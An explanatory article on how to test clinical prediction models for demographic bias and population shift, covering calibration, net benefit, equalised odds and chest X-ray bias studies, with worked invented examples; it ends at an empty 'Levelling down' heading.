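# Testing clinical prediction models for demographic bias and population shift before deployment

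## What clinical prediction models do and how their performance is measured

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate current outcomes, such as whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, while prognostic models estimate future ones, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis or kidney injury, or die within 30 days. Hospitals use the estimates to decide whom to treat, refer or watch more closely. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, but note that very few models reach routine use.

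A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly in a subgroup, meaning patients who share a characteristic such as an age band, a sex or an ethnicity. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, cites two examples. Chest X-ray classifiers that performed well overall missed disease most often in intersectional minority subgroups (those combining several characteristics), and a care-management algorithm scored Black patients lower than comparably ill White patients because it used cost in place of health need. Performance can also fall when the target population, the patients on whom a hospital intends to use the model, differs from the training population, the patients whose records developers used to build it.

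### From past records to a flagged patient

Developers build a clinical prediction model from the records of past patients. For each patient, they collect predictors, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the outcome that followed. A statistical or machine-learning method then finds the combination of predictors that best fits the recorded outcomes.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the full formula for a model that estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was trained on 2,188 patients, of whom 135 died. Its eight predictors include age, sex, low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and a previous heart attack. The model multiplies each predictor's value by a weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula e^*s* /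 (1 + e^*s*). For example, suppose a 70-year-old woman has ST elevation, an electrical sign of heart-muscle injury, in four leads of the electrocardiogram and none of the other listed conditions. Her score is −2.93, which gives a risk of 5.1%. Low blood pressure would add 1.39 to her score and raise her risk to 17.6%. Random forests and neural networks use more flexible calculations than a weighted sum, but they also output a probability, and the same tests apply to it.

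Hospitals commonly tie an action to a threshold, the predicted risk above which the model flags a patient. With a threshold of 10%, the heart-attack model would flag the woman only if her blood pressure were low.

Choosing a threshold requires weighing the harm of unnecessary treatment against the benefit of necessary treatment. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform advanced surgery on every patient with an estimated risk above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, in effect treating the benefit of a necessary operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. At a threshold of 5%, they accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary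 one, and at 40%, up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds across that whole range, so there is no single correct value to look up. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, add that thresholds may change over time, and that clinicians may use the risk estimate to make a decision without a fixed threshold.

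### Errors at a threshold

The table below gives an invented example. A hospital applies one model, with a threshold of 10%, to 1,000 patients under 65 and 1,000 patients aged 65 and over.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the outcome | 50 | 200 |
| Patients flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged patients with the outcome | 30 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
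| False-positive rate | 7.4% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 40% |

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the outcome: 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The model flags 30 of the 50 younger patients with the outcome, a sensitivity of 60%, and 160 of the 200 older ones, a sensitivity of 80%. It therefore misses 20 younger patients and 40 older ones.

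The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. The model flags 70 of the 950 younger patients without the outcome (7.4%) and 240 of the 800 older patients without it (30%).

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. It is 30 of 100 in the younger group and 160 of 400 in the older group.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are calculated on patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Positive predictive value is calculated on flagged patients, so Van Calster and colleagues consider it more relevant to a clinician at the bedside. A model can also perform better for a group on some measures and worse on others. Older patients with the outcome are more likely to be flagged than younger ones, and their flags are more likely to be correct, but older patients without the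 outcome are also about four times as likely to be flagged.

A hospital that pooled all 2,000 patients would report a sensitivity of 76%, which is not accurate for either group. Subgroup evaluation avoids this problem by computing the model's performance separately for each subgroup.

### Ranking, calibration and net benefit

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 is perfect. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a single threshold. Statisticians call a model's ability to separate these two groups of patients "discrimination", which here doesn't mean unfair treatment.

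AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the model's AUROC of 0.91, but the probabilities would then be too low to justify advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk of cancer. They add that no AUROC is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC can mislead when the outcome is rare. Petersen and colleagues repeat the common warning that it can, and mention as an alternative the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reject the warning and object that the alternative varies with prevalence. This objection is serious when comparing subgroups. The two age groups in the table have prevalences of 5% and 20%, so they could differ on the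 unadjusted precision-recall measure even if the model ranked patients equally well in both. Petersen and colleagues accept that the measure needs rescaling before it is used to compare groups.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. Testers usually start by checking the average level, dividing the number of outcomes observed by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. In a test on 894 women, the ADNEX model had a ratio of 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

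The calibration slope describes the spread of the predictions. Testers fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's score *s*, and the slope is the coefficient of *s*. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with risks set too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

A model can perform well on one measure and poorly on another. When Riley and colleagues applied the heart-attack model to 38,642 further patients, its AUROC was 0.81 and its ratio of observed to expected deaths was almost ideal at 1.01, but its calibration slope was 0.72. A plot of predicted against observed risk showed that the problem was in predictions above 20%, which were too high. Calibration was very good between 5% and 10%, where Riley and colleagues place the more relevant clinical thresholds. They conclude that the model might still be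 useful, since a doctor would probably treat high-risk and very-high-risk patients alike.

Calibration by group is a stricter requirement. In the notation of Petersen and colleagues, a model is calibrated by group if P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r* for every risk *r* and every group *g*, where *Y* is the outcome, *R* the predicted risk and *G* the group. A predicted risk of 10% must therefore mean 10% for younger and older patients alike. The invented table cannot show that the model meets this requirement, because it does not give the individual predictions. Its figures are compatible with calibration by group, since the outcome occurs in more than 10% of flagged patients in both groups (30% and 40%) and in less than 10% of unflagged ones (2.2% and 6.7%), consistent with the 10% threshold.

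Calibration alone is not enough either. Petersen and colleagues observe that a model which assigns everyone in a group that group's prevalence is perfectly calibrated but gives a doctor very little information. For the patients in the table, such a model would predict a risk of 5% for every younger patient and 20% for every older one. It would flag all the older patients and none of the younger, and its AUROC within each age group would be 0.5.

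Net benefit accounts for the consequences of errors. It equals true positives per patient minus false positives per patient weighted by the odds of the threshold. At a 10% threshold, the odds are 1 to 9. ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is small because almost half of the women had cancer.

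*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the guidance, recommends four things as essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are not on that list. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model with strong AUROC or calibration after deployment can still harm patients through the treatment decisions it prompts.

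### Internal, external and local validation

All of these measures depend on whose records the testers use. Testing a model on the same records that built it overstates its performance, because the model has also fitted chance patterns in those records, a problem called overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a model to each sample to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten noise variables. In small samples, the AUROC on the data used to fit the model ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the full dataset.

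Internal validation corrects for this using only data from the training population. In cross-validation, developers divide the records into five or ten groups, build the model on all but one, test it on the group left out, and repeat until every group has been left out once. Bootstrapping makes a similar correction using repeated random samples of the records. Collins and colleagues advise against the popular alternative of a single random split, because it wastes data and researchers may be tempted to split again until the result looks good.

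External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or period that did not supply its training data. Good internal performance is weak evidence that the model will perform well on these patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes models of hospital-acquired kidney injury that researchers built on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and then tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, so it did not reveal that the models increasingly overestimated risk as the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

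Local validation tests a model on patients of the hospital that intends to use it. An external validation may use whatever dataset was available, and the patients in it may be unlike the hospital's own. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) recommend local validation before every deployment and at intervals afterwards. One way to do this is in silent mode, where the model makes predictions for current patients, staff do not act on the predictions, and testers compare them with the patients' actual outcomes.

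### Kinds of population shift

Population shift is any difference between the training and target populations that may change a model's performance. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard classification, in which *X* stands for the predictors and *Y* for the outcome.

Covariate shift is a change in patient characteristics, P(*X*), while the risk for a patient with given characteristics, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Hospitals routinely differ in this way. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of intensive-care records from across the United States, compares a hospital that has younger patients and more African American patients with one that has older patients. Such a shift can change a model's overall performance even when its performance within each subgroup stays the same. If the model in the table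 were used at a hospital with 1,500 younger patients and 500 older ones, and performed as before in each age group, its overall sensitivity would drop from 76% to 71%.

Label shift is a change in prevalence, P(*Y*), while the distribution of predictors among patients with and without the outcome, P(*X*|*Y*), stays the same. Suppose that at a second hospital 100 of the 1,000 younger patients have the outcome instead of 50. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay at 60% and 7.4%, but positive predictive value rises from 30% to roughly 48%, because the model now flags 60 patients with the outcome and about 66 without it. Calibration worsens because the odds of the outcome rise from 5:95 to 10:90, a factor of 2.1, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds rise by that factor. If the model was well calibrated before, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of 19%. Lasko,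 Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, consider label shift the easy case, at least for simple linear models, because a single adjustment to the odds corrects the predictions.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between patient characteristics and the outcome, P(*Y*|*X*). A revised treatment protocol can cause it, and so can deploying the model. If flags lead to effective treatment, fewer flagged patients have the outcome and the predictions become too high. Changing the definition of the outcome has a similar effect. Lasko and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance of the sepsis model sold by the records vendor Epic to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data.

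Butler and colleagues judge that most shifts in healthcare are mixtures of more than one type. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the assumption that the relation between patient characteristics and the outcome stays the same when those characteristics change, since an unmeasured factor may cause both to change. Which repair works depends on the cause of the shift. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital whose patients' data look different. Investigators reweight the data as if the patients themselves differed, but this hardly helps because the real difference is in the monitoring equipment.

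### Four views of what a test must show

Researchers who agree on these definitions can still disagree about which results should permit deployment. Some require equalised odds, meaning equal sensitivity and an equal false-positive rate in every subgroup, so that no group bears more of the model's errors. Others require accurate risk estimates and a positive net benefit in each subgroup, and accept unequal error rates where prevalence differs. A third group holds that testers must explain what produced a gap between subgroups before treating it as evidence of a fault in the model. A fourth wants every hospital to test the model on its own patients, before deployment and repeatedly afterwards.

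## The case for equal error rates across groups

A patient whose disease goes undetected may get no treatment, and the harm is the same whatever group the patient belongs to. Those who want equal error rates start from this fact. The model in the invented example misses 40% of younger patients with the outcome and 20% of older ones. On this view, the model should not pass, because younger patients bear more of the harm and a good average for the whole hospital does not help them.

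Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, argue that software used for triage, where it helps decide which patients a clinician sees first, should miss disease at equal rates across age, sex and ethnic groups. A patient with a wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who can use other symptoms and tests to correct it, but a patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy waits longer and may miss treatment. They want equal rates even where prevalence differs, because patients in a group whose disease is missed more often are at a disadvantage even if low prevalence is the reason.

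*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal error rates as a criterion for decisions in areas such as credit, employment and education. The criterion also shifts the burden of poor data from the minority group to the developer. Developers may have fewer or less informative records for a minority, and the model then makes more errors for that group. If nobody may use the model until the error rates match, the developer has a reason to collect better predictors for that group.

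The check needs only each patient's group, the model's prediction and the actual outcome, so a hospital can run it on a vendor's model without knowing the formula. But the check cannot show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations which call for different judgments about fairness can produce identical figures.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds, the requirement of equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates, means that for any two groups *a* and *b*,

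P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *b*), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0,

where *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model flags the patient, *Y* is the outcome and *G* the group. With *y* = 1 the formula compares sensitivities, and with *y* = 0 it compares false-positive rates.

Real models rarely have exactly equal error rates across groups, so testers measure the size of the difference. Yao (2026), in *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball*, defines the equalised odds difference as the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false-positive rate. In the invented example, the sensitivities are 60% and 80%, a gap of 20 points, and the false-positive rates are 7.4% and 30%, a gap of 22.6 points, so the equalised odds difference is 22.6 points, or 0.226.

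Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which for a clinical model requires only equal sensitivity. It closely fits the argument from missed diagnoses, but it does not limit false positives. A developer could satisfy it by flagging far more healthy patients in one group than in another.

They reject a different criterion, demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. In the example, 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones have the outcome, so a perfect model would flag those shares. That model would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity.

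Some hospitals may use the same model at different thresholds. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, describe a stricter version of equalised odds for this case. It requires predicted risks to have the same distribution in every group among patients who have the outcome, and also among patients who don't. A model that meets this condition has equal error rates across groups at any threshold.

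Error rates are the most common basis for fairness checks in research on health records. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of bias in models built on these records. Nine studies compared error rates or similar quantities between groups, three compared predictions regardless of outcome, and only one checked calibration. Hospitals had not deployed any of the models.

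### Running the test

Testers fix the threshold before they look at results from the test patients, because a threshold chosen afterwards can hide a gap between groups. Ideally, they use the threshold that the hospital will use, but researchers often choose one by a statistical rule instead. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the threshold that maximised the F1 score, a kind of average of positive predictive value and sensitivity. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, set the threshold so that each model had 80% sensitivity on a separate set of patients. Neither rule accounts for the harm of unnecessary treatment, and a gap at one threshold may shrink or grow at another.

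Next, testers list the subgroups, including intersectional ones, and usually pick a reference group, such as the largest. They then compute sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each subgroup, using patients whose records were not used to build the model.

Each rate needs a margin of error, which is easy to get wrong when one patient contributes several records. Lotfinia and colleagues randomly shuffled the recorded race of X-ray patients, so that any gap between the groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in false-positive rate 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients, with all their images, reduced this to the expected 5%.

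Finally, testers compare the gap with a tolerance, which they should also set in advance. Some software flags a disparity when a group's rate divided by the reference group's rate is below 0.8 or above 1.25. *seeBias* (Ning, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces this range to the "four fifths rule" of US federal employment law and warns against treating it as definitive. The example model fails this standard because 60% divided by 80% is 0.75.

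A ratio can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same patients, depending on whether it compares sensitivities or the shares of patients missed. Sensitivities of 75% and 90% have a ratio of 0.83, which is within the range. The corresponding shares of missed patients are 25% and 10%, a ratio of 2.5, which is far outside it. Ning and colleagues note that researchers have no clear consensus on when a gap counts as evidence of bias, and that a statistically significant gap may not matter in practice. A hospital has to decide how many additional missed patients it would tolerate in one group, and the employment rule doesn't help with that decision.

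If the model fails, the remedy depends on who controls it. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, compares the options. It recommends reweighting the training records if the hospital or developer can retrain the model, or limiting the gaps between groups during training if they have the technical skill. For a vendor's fixed model, the usual remedy is to adjust the thresholds.

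Hardt and colleagues developed a method for equalizing error rates across groups. Each threshold gives a group one pair of sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the pairs from all thresholds form that group's receiver operating characteristic curve. Where two groups' curves cross, both groups can have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, each using its own threshold. If the curves have no suitable crossing, the method changes some decisions at random until the error rates match.

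Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with separate thresholds. Staff must know each patient's group, and self-reported ethnicity can be inconsistent. The number of thresholds also multiplies with each added characteristic, so four age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups would need 40, many of them estimated from very few patients. Randomly changing predictions means deliberately making them worse for some patients. Pfohl and colleagues found that retraining models with a penalty for differences between groups also worsened performance within groups almost everywhere.

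### Two early studies of chest X-rays

Much of the evidence for unequal error rates comes from chest X-rays, because hospitals have released large public collections of them that include patients' age and sex.

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the ratio of men to women in the training data affects performance. The team trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases, using 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which 56.5% were of men. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set. Every training set had the same number of images, and the male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease, so neither could explain a difference in performance. The team repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the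 data and tested each model on men and women separately.

Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training set, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and with CheXpert, a Stanford dataset.

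Larrazabal and colleagues measured AUROC, which shows how well the models ranked patients but does not give error rates at a threshold. Their experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title may suggest. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) confirmed that the training ratio matters but found that some models did worse on women even with an all-female training set. Researchers still dispute what causes the remaining gaps.

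In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured the error rates of neural networks trained on each of three collections, CheXpert, the NIH images and MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images from a Boston hospital), and on all three combined (707,626 images). One of the labels, "no finding", meant that the image showed none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of images with a disease that the model labelled "no finding", which equals 100% minus the model's sensitivity to disease of any kind. They trained each model five times from different random starting points, averaged the results, and used one threshold for all groups.

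The models looked good overall, with average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. In the Boston data, the only dataset for which the study had ethnicity and insurance information, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in more than one of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

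Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy. In the NIH data, however, underdiagnosis was highest in men and patients over 80. This exception is hard to interpret because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying.

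### Whether newer imaging models have the same gaps

Since then, developers have moved to foundation models, large networks that learn general features from many images and are then adapted to a diagnosis. These models have not removed the gaps, though the evidence differs for age, race and sex.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, it detected several conditions about as well as three radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did. In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was again more common in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about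 20 percentage points.

They also examined 48 findings in a Spanish collection. The gap in the rate of missed findings between women and men was above 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was above 20 points for 45. Some of these figures may be based on very few patients. The largest age gap was 100 points, for a breathing tube that appeared in only 163 images across all ages.

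*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) applied the 2021 underdiagnosis measure to newer networks. In CheXpert, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was higher than that for the largest age group, by 16.7 points with BiomedCLIP and 13.6 points with RAD-DINO. The rate for Black patients was higher than that for White patients by 9.5 and 10.6 points, respectively. The gap between the sexes was close to zero. When Askari and Golnari removed the information about age, sex and race that a simple linear model could extract from BiomedCLIP's features, the gap for under-40s fell to 5.4 points and AUROC fell by about 0.02. The gaps in the NIH data were small and followed a different pattern, so they did not pool the two datasets.

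Evidence on sex is mixed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a conventional network performed better on men than on women in all three collections it examined. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) repeated part of the sex-ratio experiment with foundation models. For two of them, training on images from men, women or both made no significant difference to performance on male patients. A third model, DINOv2, had no significant gaps for either sex, but it had the lowest median score.

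Lotfinia and colleagues made the most extensive comparison, testing 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine networks with 13 findings. At either of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a significant race gap in AUROC. At the shared threshold, however, 107 models had a significant race gap in false-positive rate at the Boston hospital, and 54 did at Stanford. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false-positive rates was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

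Differences in sensitivity between racial groups were not statistically significant at either hospital. This is limited evidence of equality, because sensitivity is calculated only from images that contain a given finding, and far fewer images contain it than lack it. Among Boston patients under 40, the models detected a median of 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false-positive rates of 13% and 28% respectively. A threshold that is too high for one group produces this combination of more missed disease and fewer false alarms.

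These results partly change the remedy. Balancing the training data helped reduce sex bias in a 2020 study, but Lotfinia and colleagues found that pretraining on equal numbers from each racial group left the race gap in false-positive rate almost unchanged. They suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining, but did not test whether separate thresholds would work. Thresholds alone would probably not be enough for age, because 64 of the 117 models also had significant age gaps in AUROC within hospitals, meaning they ranked patients less well in some age groups.

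### The conflict with equal predictive values

Suppose the hospital in the invented example equalises the error rates by giving the under-65s the older group's sensitivity of 80% and false-positive rate of 30%. It lowers the threshold for younger patients until the model flags 40 of the 50 with the outcome and 285 of the 950 without it. Only 40 of the 325 flagged younger patients now have the outcome, so their positive predictive value drops from 30% to 12%, while the older patients' stays at 40%. Staff would have to follow up about eight flags to find one true case among younger patients, and two or three among older ones.

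No adjustment of the model can avoid this as long as the error rates are equal. By Bayes' rule,

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / false-positive rate],

where PPV is positive predictive value. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the last term is 2.67 in both groups. The odds of having the outcome are 5 to 95 for younger patients and 20 to 80 for older ones. Multiplying unequal odds by the same number leaves them unequal.

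Under a general impossibility theorem, a model cannot have the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and positive predictive value in two groups whose prevalence differs, except in a few extreme cases. These include a model that predicts every outcome perfectly and a model with no false positives, whose positive predictive value is 100% in every group. Clinical models that catch a useful share of patients rarely avoid false positives entirely.

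Hardt and colleagues cite a related proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that risk estimates calibrated by group do not, in general, satisfy equalised odds. This conflict affects who is treated. In the example, lowering the threshold flags another 225 younger patients, of whom 10 have the outcome, an average risk of 4.4%. The hospital would treat these patients but not some older patients whose risk is just under 10%.

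The same conflict appears in real data. In the 2021 X-ray study, disease was missed more often in women and younger patients, yet a "no finding" result was more likely to be correct for them than for men and older patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in prevalence, since far fewer of the youngest patients were ill. A test comparing how often "no finding" results were correct would have identified men and older patients as the badly served groups. Ning and colleagues found a similar conflict in a model that predicts whether the heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest. Among 11,730 test patients, racial gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate were small, but positive predictive value was notably lower for Black patients than for White patients.

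Supporters of equal error rates accept the theorem's conclusion that a hospital cannot have all three equalities, but reply that the hospital must still choose which one to give up, which the theorem does not settle. Leaving the threshold alone is also a choice, and in the example it leaves undetected 20 of the 50 younger patients who have the outcome. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how the model is used. In triage, where a missed patient may wait too long for care, they give priority to missed disease.

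This reply is stronger for equal sensitivity than for equalised odds, because equal sensitivity and equal predictive value are compatible if the false-positive rates are allowed to differ. In the example, the younger group would need a sensitivity of 80% with a false-positive rate of 6.3%, which gives 40 true positives, 60 false positives and a positive predictive value of 40%. Moving the threshold cannot achieve this, because the present model already has a false-positive rate of 7.4% at a sensitivity of only 60%. The developer would need a model that better separates younger patients with the outcome from those without it. Hardt and colleagues hoped their criterion would encourage this improvement, but it may be impossible if the available predictors are less informative in younger patients.

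### A useless model can pass

Hardt and colleagues point out that a model that makes the same prediction for everyone satisfies equalised odds. If it flags nobody, sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both 0% in every group, and if it flags everybody, both are 100%.

Yao's study of injury risk in youth basketball comes close to this extreme. The data came from a public file of 1,000 records of athletes aged 14 to 18. Nobody has verified the file's origin, and the records may be simulated. Yao found that strength and endurance, two predictors in an earlier model that had seemed perfect, were enough to reproduce the injury-risk labels exactly. Yao removed both, trained a new model on 800 records and tested it on the other 200.

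The new model classified 75% of the athletes correctly, mainly because most were at low risk and it put nearly everyone in that category. It detected none of the 22 high-risk athletes, so sensitivity was zero for both girls and boys, with no gap between them. The equalised odds difference was 0.0005 by sex and 0.0172 by age, compared with 0.226 in the invented example. Positive predictive value was also zero for both sexes, because the model flagged only one girl and one boy as high-risk and was wrong about both. The data may not describe real athletes, so the case is of little use for judging injury prediction, but the same arithmetic would apply to a model used in a hospital.

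Yao concludes that small gaps do not demonstrate fairness and that testers must consider them alongside each group's sensitivity. A hospital can do this by setting a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-positive rate for every subgroup, and comparing the groups only if the model meets both. The basketball model would fail this first step. Even with these limits, a developer could close the remaining gaps by making predictions worse for the better-served group.

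## The case for accurate risks and clinical benefit in each group

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know how likely the outcome is and whether treatment at that risk does more good than harm. If fairness is judged by how well a model supports this decision, a model is fair when its predicted risks are accurate in every group and acting on them helps every group. Its error rates may still differ between groups. Older patients who go on to have the outcome often had a high risk beforehand, so an accurate model flags most of them. Younger patients who have the outcome more often had a low risk, so the same model flags a smaller share of them.

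Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that developers fit a model that predicts well and is calibrated in each subgroup, then set the threshold from the harms and benefits of treatment. If those harms and benefits are the same in every group, the best threshold is too, and patients with the same risk get the same treatment regardless of group.

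### Subgroup calibration and the effective threshold

To check the predicted risks, testers fit a smooth calibration curve of observed outcomes against predicted risks for each subgroup. They compare it with the diagonal, where the two agree. The model underestimates the group's risk where the curve lies above the diagonal and overestimates it where the curve lies below.

The height of the curve at the threshold matters most, because it is the real risk at which the hospital starts to treat that group. In the earlier example of label shift, younger patients at a second hospital had a true risk of 19% when the model predicted 10%. Staff who meant to flag these patients at a risk of 10% would actually flag them at 19%, and those with true risks between 10% and 19% would go untreated. To flag this group at a true risk of 10%, the hospital would have to lower the cut-off on the predicted risk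 to 5%. Overestimation leads staff to treat patients whose risk is too low to justify it.

A calibration curve that pools all patients can hide such errors. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an invented example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%.

| | Predicted risk | Patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
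| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

Of the 50 patients with a predicted risk of 80%, 40 are expected to have the outcome (4 men and 36 women), as are 10 of the 50 with a predicted risk of 20%. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated overall, but the hospital would treat ten men whose true risk is only 40% and leave ten women whose true risk is 60% untreated.

The usual repair is to recalibrate the model for each group, adjusting the predicted risks until they match the observed frequencies.

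### Net benefit on the example table

Calibration shows whether the risks are right, and net benefit shows whether acting on them helps. At threshold *t*, with *n* patients, TP true positives and FP false positives,

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

At a threshold of 10%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Testers compare the result with two policies that need no model, flagging nobody and flagging everybody. The table applies this to the two age groups in the running example.

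| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| True positives per patient | 0.030 | 0.160 |
| False positives per patient, divided by 9 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Net benefit of the model | 0.022 | 0.133 |
| Net benefit of flagging nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit of flagging everybody | −0.056 | 0.111 |
| Gain over the better default | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The model's net benefit is six times as high in the older group, mainly because more older patients have the outcome. Without a model, the hospital would do best to flag none of the younger patients and all of the older ones. Compared with those defaults, the model increases net benefit by 0.022 in each group, equivalent to finding 22 more patients with the outcome per 1,000 with no more false positives. For every 1,000 younger patients, it finds 30 cases and flags 70 people unnecessarily. For every 1,000 older patients, it avoids 560 unnecessary flags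 but misses 40 cases.

So the model passes this test in both groups, although its sensitivity differs by 20 percentage points. The 20 younger patients it misses are about 2% of the 900 it doesn't flag, and a hospital that sets its threshold at 10% has decided not to act on a risk that low.

Hoessly shows that the comparison requires only two proportions. A model does better than flagging nobody exactly when the outcome is more common among flagged patients than the threshold, and better than flagging everybody exactly when it is less common among unflagged patients than the threshold. The model in the running example meets both conditions in both age groups. In the example with men and women, the model fails two of the four comparisons. Its net benefit for the whole population is 0.30, compared with zero for flagging everybody or nobody. But its net benefit is 0.04 lower than flagging nobody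 for men, and 0.04 lower than flagging everybody for women. The pooled comparison doesn't reveal this because it compares the model only with policies that treat men and women alike.

### Levelling down

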